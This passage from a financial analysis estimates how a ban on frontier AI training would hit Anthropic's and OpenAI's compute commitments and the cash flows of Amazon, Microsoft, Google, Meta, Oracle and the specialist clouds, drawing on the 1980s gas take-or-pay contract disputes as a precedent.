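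These arguments hold only if the supplier can deliver. If regulators blocked a chip sale or closed a facility, as MIRI's draft treaty allows, the supplier might be excused for not delivering. But it couldn't bill for the missing capacity, and Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda have all given Anthropic some right to terminate their contracts if they miss deliveries. Compensation from the government would be uncertain. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company whose steel contract became worthless after the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output.

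### The natural gas contracts of the 1980s

American gas pipelines went through a similar crisis in the 1980s. After shortages in the 1970s, they signed long take-or-pay contracts with producers, often for three-quarters or more of what a well could deliver. Gas consumption then fell by about 20% between 1979 and 1986, close to the 21–32% of AI computing capacity that a broad ban would free. In 1984 federal regulators also released local gas distributors from much of their duty to buy minimum amounts from the pipelines. The pipelines still had to pay the producers, but their own customers could leave, as most of Anthropic's customers can now.

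Many pipelines stopped paying and argued that the collapse of the market was force majeure. Courts mostly rejected this argument. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), a federal appeals court treated taking the gas and paying for it as two alternative ways of performing the contract, so a pipeline that couldn't resell gas could still perform by paying. In *Golsen v. ONG Western* (1988), Oklahoma's supreme court likewise ruled that a fall in demand did not excuse the buyer.

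A developer's lawyers would probably cite *International Minerals v. Llano* (1985) instead. A potash producer in New Mexico had changed its equipment to comply with a new air pollution rule and needed much less gas. A federal appeals court excused it from paying for gas it didn't take, partly because the contract reduced the minimum purchase when the buyer was "unable" to receive gas. Regulation of the customer's own business can therefore excuse payment if the contract's wording allows it. But the producer no longer had a practical use for that much gas, while a developer could switch its chips to inference.

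Gas producers won most of the legal arguments but collected far less than their contracts promised. Pipeline companies' unpaid obligations grew to roughly $10 billion, more than many of them could afford, and producers often settled for less than 20 cents on the dollar. Regulators later let the companies pass part of the cost on to gas customers. Columbia Gas Transmission, a large pipeline company, filed for bankruptcy in 1991, largely because of gas contracts priced above the market.

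One reason for gas producers to settle cheaply was that gas a pipeline didn't take stayed in the ground, and they could sell it later. A cloud company can't sell an unused hour of computing later, and its chips age in the meantime. It would therefore have to insist on more cash, or quickly take the chips back and rent them to someone else.

### Could Anthropic keep paying?

Without its computing contracts, Anthropic would become very profitable if it stopped research and kept its customers. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue ran at $68 billion a year and its computing costs at about $40 billion. If research accounted for two-thirds of computing costs, as it did in the first half of the year, ending it would save about $26 billion a year and leave inference costs of $13 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter, a measure that usually excludes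 pay in shares. Since Observer puts computing at 58% of revenue, that margin implies other cash costs of 31%, or $21 billion a year. After paying for inference and these other costs, Anthropic would keep about $34 billion a year.

But Anthropic can't save the $26 billion by leaving chips idle, because it has promised to pay for most of them. Its commitments also rise steeply. After the first $70.7 billion, they average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic would therefore save money under a ban only where it could cancel a contract, let a short-term one expire or persuade a supplier to accept less.

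On 30 September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). Before setting its final share price, it also expected to raise $84.6 billion from its flotation and a private sale of shares, which would bring the total to about $231 billion. It could have less to draw on after a ban, because banks often attach conditions to credit lines and rating agencies already rate its bonds one notch below investment grade.

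The shortfall by the end of 2030, four and a quarter years after September 2026, would be:

shortfall = commitments + other costs − money available − revenue

Anthropic has $451.6 billion of commitments and $89 billion of other costs. To cover them, it needs about $310 billion of revenue over the period on top of its $231 billion. That is $73 billion a year, only 7% above its third-quarter pace.

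The table shows what happens at other levels of revenue if the ban begins immediately. Anthropic could also end its deal with SpaceXAI in mid-2027. If the $451.6 billion includes the full SpaceXAI ceiling and the deal would otherwise run until mid-2029, ending it early would save about $74 billion.

| Yearly revenue after the ban | Shortfall by end of 2030, all contracts kept | Shortfall after leaving SpaceXAI |
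|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (half the third-quarter pace) | $165 billion | $91 billion |
| $51 billion (a quarter lower) | $93 billion | $19 billion |
| $68 billion (no change) | $21 billion | None |
| $102 billion (half as much again) | None | None |

If revenue halved and Anthropic kept every contract, its money would run out in mid-2029. If revenue stayed the same, the money would last until late 2030. Anthropic would still owe about $449 billion after that, so it would probably start negotiating well before the money ran out.

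The estimates are rough. Some payments depend on deliveries that a ban might stop, which would reduce both Anthropic's costs and its suppliers' revenue. Serving more customers could also raise other costs, such as the fees Anthropic pays cloud companies for selling Claude. EconoTimes reports that Amodei has said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can meet its obligations. But a ban on new models could leave revenue lower than that plan assumes.

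How well contracts protect suppliers also depends on when a ban begins. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). By June 2026, its minimum purchase commitments had reached $265.6 billion, excluding leases. If developers' commitments keep growing faster than their revenue, a later ban would leave suppliers owed more by customers who are less able to pay.

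OpenAI may be less able to absorb a setback. It planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $4.2 billion a month, after ending 2025 with monthly revenue of about $1.7 billion. Unless its revenue grew enough to cover the difference, it would need investors' money even without a ban, and a ban could make investors reluctant to provide it.

### When suppliers would accept less

Suppliers would start to renegotiate when they expected to lose more by forcing a developer into bankruptcy. A bankrupt American company can reject contracts that it no longer wants. The cloud company then gets its capacity back, rents it out at the market price and claims the difference from the bankrupt company, usually alongside other unsecured creditors. It should therefore accept any new price above:

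market rent + recovery rate × (contract price − market rent)

Suppose the contract price is $2 an hour and the market rent has fallen 44%, to $1.12. If the developer went bankrupt and creditors recovered half of what they claimed, the supplier would end up with $1.56 an hour: $1.12 in rent from a new customer and half of the $0.88 shortfall. The developer could instead offer $1.60, a 20% discount, and both sides would be better off than in bankruptcy. If creditors recovered only a fifth, the supplier would be better off accepting any price above about $1.30. Legal costs and months without rent would make suppliers willing to accept a little less.

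If a developer defaulted after rents had risen, the supplier could take the chips back and rent them to someone else for more. The contract matters most when rents are low. But rents would probably be low because demand for AI had disappointed, which would hurt the developer's revenue too. The developer is therefore most likely to default when the contract is most valuable to the supplier, which banks call wrong-way risk.

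The large clouds have further reasons to compromise with Anthropic. Amazon has invested $13 billion in the company, and Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic failed, all three would lose a large customer and their fees for selling Claude, and Amazon and Google would also lose much of their investment. But Amazon and Google have a strong bargaining position because they collect payments from many of Anthropic's customers. They would also worry that if they gave Anthropic a discount, other customers would demand the same.

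A settlement might spread payments over more years, replace older chips with fewer new ones or give suppliers shares instead of cash. Anthropic's contracts already allow something similar, letting it issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares, to cover lease payments to Broadcom. The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. UA.News also lists potential financing of $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Together, the three sources total $77 billion. That would cover the shortfall if revenue stayed the same, but not the $93 billion shortfall if revenue fell by a quarter and Anthropic kept all its contracts. Broadcom could still report lease income that Anthropic paid in notes, but it would have no cash from those payments until Anthropic repaid the notes or Broadcom sold them.

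Broadcom would also bear part of the loss if Anthropic defaulted on the $63 billion arrangement. If the equipment then sold for less than 72.5% of what Anthropic still owed, Broadcom would have to make up the difference. If Anthropic owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion and quotes a credit analyst who thinks TPUs would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies use them.

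## How exposed are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta?

A broad ban would probably cost Microsoft and Amazon several billion dollars a year in revenue from renting out computing power. Meta would mostly save money, because it rents out almost none. Google could gain or lose, because it rents out a lot of computing power but also owns a frontier AI laboratory. All four could cut their chip purchases by more than they lost in rental revenue, which would leave chipmakers with much of the financial loss.

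### What the latest accounts show

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had revenue of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, according to Amazon (2026). Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026) reports that AWS brings in 23% of the company's revenue but 63% of its operating profit. By July, Amazon's AI cloud services and its chip business were each bringing in more than $25 billion a year, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). The two figures may overlap, because Amazon rents out its own chips for AI.

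OpenAI and Anthropic provided only about 6% of AWS revenue in the second quarter, according to estimates by the investment bank Jefferies in Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026). Jefferies expected their share to rise to 12–18% in the third quarter, or $5.5–8.3 billion. The two developers make up a much larger share of Amazon's backlog, which is contracted revenue not yet earned. VectorShift puts the backlog at $496 billion in June. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two developers, which would be half of that backlog.

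Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, had quarterly revenue of $33.2 billion, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Jefferies estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 25% of Azure's revenue in the second quarter. If that share still holds, they pay Azure about $8.3 billion a quarter. This is plausible, since The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, mostly with Microsoft.

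Microsoft's backlog has reached $677 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. Jefferies attributes 30–40% of it to OpenAI and Anthropic. In February, OpenAI alone made up 45% of a smaller backlog, according to Bloomberg figures in Sky News Arabia's *ما مدى واقعية تراكم طلبات بـ1.6 تريليون دولار في مجال الـAI؟*, so Microsoft may now depend on it a little less. The largest item is still OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure. AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, which makes it harder to judge how well they would protect Microsoft than how well Anthropic's would.

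Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and its backlog reached $561 billion, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Jefferies attributes about 40% of the backlog, or roughly $224 billion, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google, $114.5 billion, would account for only about half of that.

Jefferies also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic provide 45% of revenue at Google Cloud Platform, the part of Google Cloud that sells computing. That looks too high if it counts only what they pay to rent computing. Even if the platform earned only half of Google Cloud's revenue, 45% of the platform's revenue would be $6.9 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, but about $3.75 billion of that went to SpaceX, leaving about $6.2 billion for Google, Amazon and everyone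 else. OpenAI also rents from Google, but it rents mostly from other companies. Jefferies may have counted sales of complete TPU systems, or what Google's customers pay for Claude, which Google could keep selling under a broad ban.

Meta has no large cloud business. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the quarter, and all but about $1.5 billion came from advertising. Meta also buys computing from other companies, and AIStockWire counts $65.2 billion of these contracts.

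The table covers July to September 2026 unless it gives another period. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates (operating cash flow) minus its capital spending.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google (Alphabet) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $46.0 billion | $33.2 billion | $30.7 billion | None |
| Backlog | $496 billion (June) | $677 billion | $561 billion | None |
| Share of backlog from OpenAI and Anthropic | 45–50% | 30–40% | about 40% | None |
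| Capital spending | $77.3 billion | $45.2 billion | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | $220 billion | $175 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $168.3 billion (12 months) | $58.0 billion | $42.3 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$42.4 billion (12 months) | +$18.6 billion | −$9.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Amazon's capital spending for the quarter comes from 熊's *亞馬遜AI資本開支年飆82%！ Q3自由現金流轉負 盤後曾瀉逾一成* (2026), and Microsoft's operating cash flow comes from IT之家's *微软 2027 财年第一财季营收 922.79 亿美元、同比增 19%* (2026). Microsoft's free cash flow is higher than its operating cash flow minus its capital spending, probably because the capital spending figure includes leases and equipment that it hadn't yet paid for.

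In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The accounts support this projection for the four without Oracle. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together had $7.4 billion left after capital spending, but Amazon's cash outflow after capital spending over the previous 12 months grew from $7.6 billion in June to $42.4 billion in September, which almost certainly outweighed the others' surplus. The companies would therefore enter a ban with less spare cash than they had a year or two ago.

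### Four effects on cash

A ban would change a large technology company's cash flow in four ways:

- **Lost rent:** Outside developers would stop needing chips for research, so the owner would have to find new customers for them.
- **Lower prices:** The surplus of chips would reduce what other customers pay.
- **In-house research:** A company with its own frontier laboratory could use that laboratory's chips for something else, and buy fewer in future.
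- **Existing models:** The company could keep selling the models it already has, including other developers'.

Assume that contracts no longer hold up the old prices and that the company can rent out every chip at the new price. It then gains from a broad ban if:

own research chips × new rent > chips rented to others × fall in rent

If rents fell by 25%, the central estimate for the first year with no new chips, a company would gain if its own research used more than a third as many chips as it rented out. If rents fell by 44%, its research would have to use more than 78% as many. Meta would be well above both thresholds because it rents out almost nothing, but a company that only rents out its chips would always lose. This calculation leaves out any profit the company's research would have earned in later years.

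### Google in dollars

Epoch AI has estimated how Google divided its chips at the end of 2025, so the four effects can be worked out for that date. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents in use. Half served its cloud business, and outside customers used 65% of that half, or 1.11 million.
- DeepMind used 1.58 million in total, 60% of them for research, or 950,000.
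- Anthropic and other frontier developers rented 400,000 of the 1.11 million and used 60% of those, or 240,000, for research. The 400,000 is a guess, equal to about a third of Anthropic's total.
- Before the ban, every chip rented for $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year.
- A broad ban stops all this research and lowers rents by 25%. A narrow ban stops 12% of it and lowers rents by 3%.
- New customers take all the freed chips immediately. Google's sales of existing models, staff costs and electricity bill don't change.

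Under a broad ban, each rented chip would earn $4,380 less a year than before, and each chip that DeepMind gave up would earn $13,140 a year.

| Change in Google's yearly cash | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|
| Outside developers' research chips, rented again at the new price | less than −$0.1 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| Lower prices on other rentals | −$0.6 billion | −$3.8 billion |
| DeepMind's research chips, rented to new customers | +$1.9 billion | +$12.5 billion |
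| Sales of existing models | No change | No change |
| **Total** | **+$1.4 billion** | **+$7.6 billion** |

(The narrow-ban column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Under a broad ban, Google would lose $4.9 billion in income from chips it already rents out, but earn $12.5 billion by renting out chips it had never rented out before. If converting those chips took one to three months, the first year's gain would be $1–3 billion smaller. Under a narrow ban, Google might not gain anything, because DeepMind would probably keep its chips for models just below the cap.

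The broad-ban result depends heavily on how far rents fall. If they fell by 44%, Google would gain less than $1 billion. If they fell by 63%, as they might if world capacity doubled while permitted demand did not grow, it would lose about $6 billion a year on these chips. The result is less sensitive to DeepMind's size. If rents fell by 25%, Google would still gain as long as DeepMind's research used more than 370,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold is well below 60% of the low end of Epoch AI's range for DeepMind, which is about 600,000.

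Google could struggle to find outside customers for 950,000 H100-equivalents, since many are TPUs. But Google is short of capacity itself and rents chips from others. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects this to reduce profit margins in the near term, CNA reports. If DeepMind's freed chips replaced the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents that Google rents from SpaceX, Google could end that deal and save $11 billion a year. That is about three times what the same number of chips would earn on the market at the lower price.

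Simply switching off DeepMind's research chips would save much less. If half of the $16.8 billion that Alphabet spent in 2025, mainly on shared AI research, went on computing, the computing cost about $8 billion, which matches the cost of running 950,000 H100-equivalents at just under $1 an hour each. Most of that is depreciation, the yearly share of a purchase price that Google has already paid. Turning the chips off would save only the electricity, about $1 billion a year at 12 cents an hour for each H100-equivalent. The rest of the $16.8 billion went on staff, data and smaller items such as legal costs, and Google could save some of that if it didn't move its researchers to permitted work.

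### Why Microsoft and Amazon would lose

Synergy Research estimates that AI services make up about a third of the cloud market (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). If Azure has the same mix, about $44 billion of its $133 billion in annual revenue comes from AI. A 25% fall in the prices of all Azure's AI services would then cost Microsoft $11 billion a year, or 8% of Azure's revenue.

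Microsoft would need to free about 840,000 H100-equivalents from its own frontier research to make up the loss. That is close to the roughly 900,000 that OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025, and Microsoft's work on its own models is probably not on that scale.

Microsoft would lose more if the chips stood idle. OpenAI and Anthropic pay Azure roughly $33 billion a year. If half of that pays for research, about $17 billion of Azure's annual revenue would depend on finding new uses for those chips. Contracts would protect Microsoft from much of this risk until they ended or the developers negotiated lower payments.

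Amazon would lose about $6 billion a year if prices fell by 25% on the $25 billion of AI cloud revenue it reported in July. The loss would double to almost $13 billion, or 7% of AWS revenue, if Amazon's chip revenue were entirely separate from its AI cloud revenue and chip prices also fell by 25%. Amazon's exposure is growing faster than Microsoft's. Amazon's customers have yet to use most of the capacity in its backlog, and Jefferies' estimates imply that the two developers' share of AWS revenue at least doubled in one quarter.

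Amazon might find new customers fairly easily for any capacity freed by a ban. Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors last summer that even $220 billion of capital spending wouldn't meet all of the year's demand, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. VectorShift reports that customers have already reserved most of the capacity Amazon plans for 2027. But Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of the largest commitments, so a ban that stopped their research could reduce this demand considerably.

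Sales of existing models, including Claude, would replace part of the lost rent. The fees that Anthropic pays its sales partners, mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). That is about a third of the roughly $8 billion of sales made through the three clouds. At the same rates, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would bring them about $11 billion a year. The fees would shrink if Anthropic cut prices to fill idle chips, unless higher sales volume made up for it.

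Microsoft has a better arrangement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it now keeps everything Azure earns from OpenAI's models, after previously passing on 20%. Under a ban, Microsoft would lose less the more chips it could move from OpenAI's research to running OpenAI's existing models for Azure customers. Limits on serving models would threaten this income as well as Amazon's and Google's fees.

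### Why Meta would save

If Meta Superintelligence Labs used 60% of its roughly 1.0 million H100-equivalents for research, as other laboratories do, a broad ban would free about 600,000 of them. Meta could earn $7.9 billion a year by renting these out at $1.50 an hour each, and Epoch AI notes that the company may start renting out some of its capacity.

Meta would probably use most of the chips itself. It has just launched an AI assistant called Muse and a frontier model called Muse Wonder. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said that winning more users for Muse "will require significant investment" (Freedom Bunker, *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains*, 2026). Chips from the research clusters could meet part of that need without new purchases.

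Meta's advertising business pays for its AI spending and doesn't depend on training larger general models. Li told investors that AI already brings in substantial extra advertising revenue through better recommendations, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). She described the investment in the superintelligence laboratory as a way to create new sources of revenue. Under a ban, Meta could lose those future sources, but it would not lose an existing business.

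Meta's contracts with other cloud companies would limit the savings. It would probably have to keep paying for the capacity its suppliers had delivered, even if it had plenty of its own chips.

### Costs that would remain

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Closing one after a ban would therefore save only about 2% of its original cost each year.

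Depreciation on existing equipment would continue to reduce reported profit, though the companies have usually already paid for it. Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026) reports that AWS added about $147 billion of property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about $65 billion a year earlier. If 60% of this was servers and Amazon writes them off evenly over six years, those nine months of purchases will add about $15 billion a year to its costs until the early 2030s. AWS earns $71 billion a year in operating profit, so it could absorb that, but its margins would fall if revenue stopped growing.

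According to VectorShift, Jassy says that servers pay for themselves in under three years on contracts of five years or more. A server that takes exactly three years to pay for itself at the old rent would take four years if rents fell 25% and more than five if they fell 44%. At the lowest rent, an Amazon server without a long contract might wear out or become obsolete before it earned a profit. The buildings would be a smaller problem, because Amazon expects to earn money from them for more than 30 years.

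Cloud providers would still have to pay for their leases and purchase agreements after a ban. At the end of 2025, Amazon owed $106.9 billion on operating leases, $96.4 billion on leases that had not yet begun and $84.8 billion on purchases it couldn't cancel, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts. About $31 billion of this falls due in 2027. These sums also cover warehouses and the rest of Amazon's business, so a ban would make only some of the spending unnecessary.

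Power can be a fixed cost too. A cloud company that buys electricity as it needs it pays less when its chips are idle. But a company that has agreed to buy a minimum amount for many years, or to pay a utility for a new grid connection, owes the money even if the site uses no electricity. It might be able to resell some of the power.

None of this would bankrupt the four companies. Alphabet ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and Meta had $82.5 billion. Amazon has been borrowing heavily, and Exame reports that its interest bill more than tripled in a year to $1.7 billion a quarter, which is still small next to its quarterly operating profit of $28.1 billion.

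### How lower capital spending would protect cash

Modest cuts in capital spending would stop the current cash outflows. Amazon spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment in the year to September, after deducting incentives and proceeds from sales of such assets, so a 20% cut would have raised its free cash flow to zero. To reach the same point in the third quarter, Alphabet would have needed to spend 18% less and Meta 6% less.

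A broad ban would give them reason to cut spending by more than that. The four companies planned to spend about $735 billion in 2026. If 60% of it buys servers and a quarter of those servers are for frontier research, ending those purchases would save $110 billion a year. That is several times what Microsoft and Amazon would lose from a 25% fall in prices. The companies could also use chips freed from research to serve customers instead of buying new ones, so the cut in the first year could be deeper.

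Lower component prices could add to the savings. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, Boston 25 News reports. If accelerator orders dropped, memory would probably become cheaper again.

The companies couldn't stop spending immediately if a ban came, because some equipment is already on its way and unfinished buildings bring in no revenue. They would save the most if the ban came before they placed their next large orders. Alphabet plans to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026, and Amazon CEO Andy Jassy expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would require a lot of new capacity.

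Their own contracts could also make it harder for them to stop building. If Amazon stopped, it couldn't bill for the undelivered part of its backlog. But if a developer no longer wanted the capacity, both sides could gain by cancelling the contract. Suppose Anthropic had agreed to pay $10 billion over four years for chips that Amazon had yet to buy. If 45% of rent goes towards the chip, as estimated earlier, Amazon could save about $4.5 billion on hardware, plus the cost of running it. Amazon should accept any cancellation fee larger than the profit it expected, and Anthropic would save the rest of the rent. The chipmaker would lose the $4.5 billion sale, unless Amazon had already placed an order that it couldn't cancel.

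## How exposed are Oracle and the specialist clouds?

Oracle and the specialist clouds are in a weaker position than the four larger companies because they have borrowed much more relative to their earnings. In May 2026 Oracle's debt was about 4.3 times its yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), according to Ranganathan's *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. The ratios for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all below 1. CoreWeave's debt is about 5.2 times its adjusted EBITDA, annualised from the latest quarter, and unlike Oracle it has no large software business to fall back on.

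### Borrowing against chips and contracts

A specialist cloud usually signs a customer to a multi-year contract before it buys the chips. It then sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and own the chips, and the subsidiary borrows against both. The lender pays out the loan in stages as the equipment arrives. Once the chips are running, the customer's rent covers operating costs, interest and monthly repayments. The cloud company needs to repay the loan before the chips lose most of their value, and any rent it collects after the loan is repaid is largely profit.

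CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023, $7.5 billion in 2024 and $8.5 billion in March 2026, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) lists effective interest rates of 15% on the oldest of these loans, 11% on the second and 7% on the newest. The newest is non-recourse, so if the subsidiary that borrowed the money defaults, the lenders can take its assets but can't pursue the parent company. One customer's failure therefore might not bankrupt the whole group, but the parent would lose the subsidiary's spare cash, which it needs to pay its own unsecured bonds.

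### How far could rents fall?

Suppose a company buys an H100 for $31,000 and rents it out continuously for $2 an hour. It borrows 80% of the price at 9%, the effective rate on two of CoreWeave's loans, and repays the loan in equal monthly instalments over four years. Running the chip costs about 60 cents an hour, including electricity, staff and building rent. This is CoreWeave's third-quarter cash operating costs of $1.4 billion spread over its 1.6 gigawatts of active power, at 1,450 watts per H100.

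| | Per chip per year |
|---|---|
| Rent | $17,520 |
| Running costs | −$5,256 |
| Interest and loan repayments | −$7,406 |
| **Cash left** | **$4,858** |

Depreciation affects the company's reported profit but not whether it can pay its lender. If the company writes the chip off evenly over six years, depreciation is $5,167 a year. Subtracting that and about $2,000 of interest leaves a first-year profit of roughly $5,100.

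The lowest rent at which the company can still pay its debt is:

break-even rent = running cost per hour + yearly debt payments ÷ hours in a year

With these numbers it is $1.45 an hour, 28% below the starting rent. The next table compares that 28% with the fall in rents estimated earlier for each kind of ban, assuming no new chips and no growth in demand.

| Case | Rent at elasticity 1 | Cash left per year | Rent at elasticity 0.5 | Cash left per year |
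|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | $1.94 | $4,300 | $1.88 | $3,800 |
| Broad ban | $1.50 | $500 | $1.12 | −$2,900 |
| Serving limits on half of frontier inference | $1.30 | −$1,300 | $0.84 | −$5,300 |
| Serving limits on all frontier inference | $1.10 | −$3,000 | $0.60 | −$7,400 |

A narrow ban would hardly threaten this company, but a broad one could leave it barely able to cover its costs. The fall in rent it could survive would be smaller if its loan had a higher interest rate or the chip sometimes stood idle. At 15% interest, it could survive a fall of up to 23%. At 9% interest, but with no customer for the chip for a fifth of the year, the limit would be 10%.

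Older loans are safer. After two years the company would owe about $13,500. If the lender agreed to spread that over another four years, the break-even rent would drop to $1.06, and the company could survive even the 44% fall. Lenders would often have good reason to agree if they expected the chips to keep working that long.

### What the accounts show

The calculation for one chip assumes the owner has to accept the market rent. Most of the companies' chips are under contract, so income from them would fall more slowly. The figures below cover July to September 2026 for CoreWeave and Nebius, and June to August for Oracle.

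| | CoreWeave | Nebius | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $0.98 billion | $19.3 billion, including $7.4 billion from cloud infrastructure |
| Operating income | $207 million | $50 million | $6.7 billion |
| Backlog | $132.5 billion | $38.7 billion | $664 billion |
| Debt | $46.9 billion | $5.75 billion raised in the quarter | $125 billion |
| Planned capital spending | $37–39 billion (2026) | about $27 billion (2026) | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) |

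CoreWeave's debt grew from $25.1 billion in March to $35.6 billion in June and $46.9 billion in September. The June figure comes from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) and the September figure from IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) reports $846 million of net interest for the quarter and expects to pay $1.05–1.15 billion in the fourth.

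CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA of $2.26 billion was more than enough to cover the interest. If costs had stayed the same, revenue could have fallen by almost 39% before CoreWeave could no longer pay it. But CoreWeave also has to repay principal, and its March schedule had $5.7 billion due in 2027, or about $1.4 billion a quarter. Together with the third quarter's interest, this would have used up all of the adjusted EBITDA even if rents had not fallen.

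As new sites open, CoreWeave expects its revenue to reach an annual rate of $20–21 billion by the end of 2026. If it keeps 62% of that as adjusted EBITDA, as it did in the third quarter, it could lose about 13% of revenue and still pay its interest and the principal on the March schedule. The loss it could absorb is probably smaller, because the schedule leaves out everything CoreWeave has borrowed since.

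Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Circlo (2026). Its backlog is less concentrated. Alpha Spread reports that no customer accounted for more than 35% of the backlog in late 2025, down from 85% at the start of that year. Microsoft and Meta, two of the largest customers, could easily afford to keep paying after a ban, but OpenAI, another large customer, might not be able to.

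Nebius relies more on its customers' money. More than 90% of the value of the contracts it signed in the third quarter came with prepayments, and these covered all the related capital spending, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026). In the second quarter, prepayments covered only 50–60%. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reports that Nebius expects to recover its investment in 19 months, typically on contracts of one to three years. Short contracts would expose it to lower rents sooner, but by then it might have recovered much of what it spent.

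About a third of Nebius' revenue in the quarter was a one-off gain from a new arrangement in which partners pay for the computing equipment and Nebius provides the platform. The company had $7.4 billion in cash at the end of September, but Infobae's *Nebius eleva un 12% el beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026) reports that it plans to invest $40–45 billion in 2027. A ban early in 2027 would give it a chance to cancel some of that investment.

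Oracle's income is steadier because a ban on training would barely affect its software licences, support and cloud applications. These earned $9.7 billion in the quarter (Oracle, 2026), equivalent to about $39 billion a year. Even at an average interest rate of 6%, Oracle would pay only $7.5 billion a year in interest on its debt.

The bigger risk for Oracle is its data centre leases. In February it had $261 billion of leases that had not yet begun, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026). Spread over 17 years, they would cost about $15 billion a year. Ranganathan reports that Oracle's deals with customers last no more than five years. If every customer left after five years, Oracle would still owe its landlords about $180 billion.

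OpenAI accounts for roughly half of Oracle's backlog, according to a July report by the rating agency S&P, summarised by PPC Land (2026). Oracle also depends directly on training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told analysts on an earnings call covered by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. S&P says OpenAI's ability to pay depends partly on its models remaining market leaders. A broad ban would make it harder for competitors to overtake OpenAI, but it could also discourage the investors whose money OpenAI needs.

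Oracle has started to pass some of the risk on to its customers. Most of the $30 billion of AI contracts it signed in the summer require customers to pay in advance or supply their own chips, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. If one of these customers stopped training, it would already own the idle chips or have paid for them. Oracle would still have to pay for the building once the customer's contract ended.

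### Lambda, Nscale and SpaceXAI

Lambda and Nscale have yet to deliver most of the capacity in their large contracts with Anthropic. If a ban came before Lambda secured the site that most of its deal depends on, Lambda would lose most of its expected revenue but also avoid most of the spending. A ban would hurt either company most if it came after the company had ordered the chips but before Anthropic had accepted them, because the company could owe the manufacturer while Anthropic owed it nothing.

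SpaceXAI's sites are mostly finished, but its contract offers little protection once Anthropic can give notice in early 2027. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could run more of its own Grok models on the chips, though it would need many more users to replace the lost rent. SpaceX also has its rocket and satellite businesses to support it.

### A ranking by exposure

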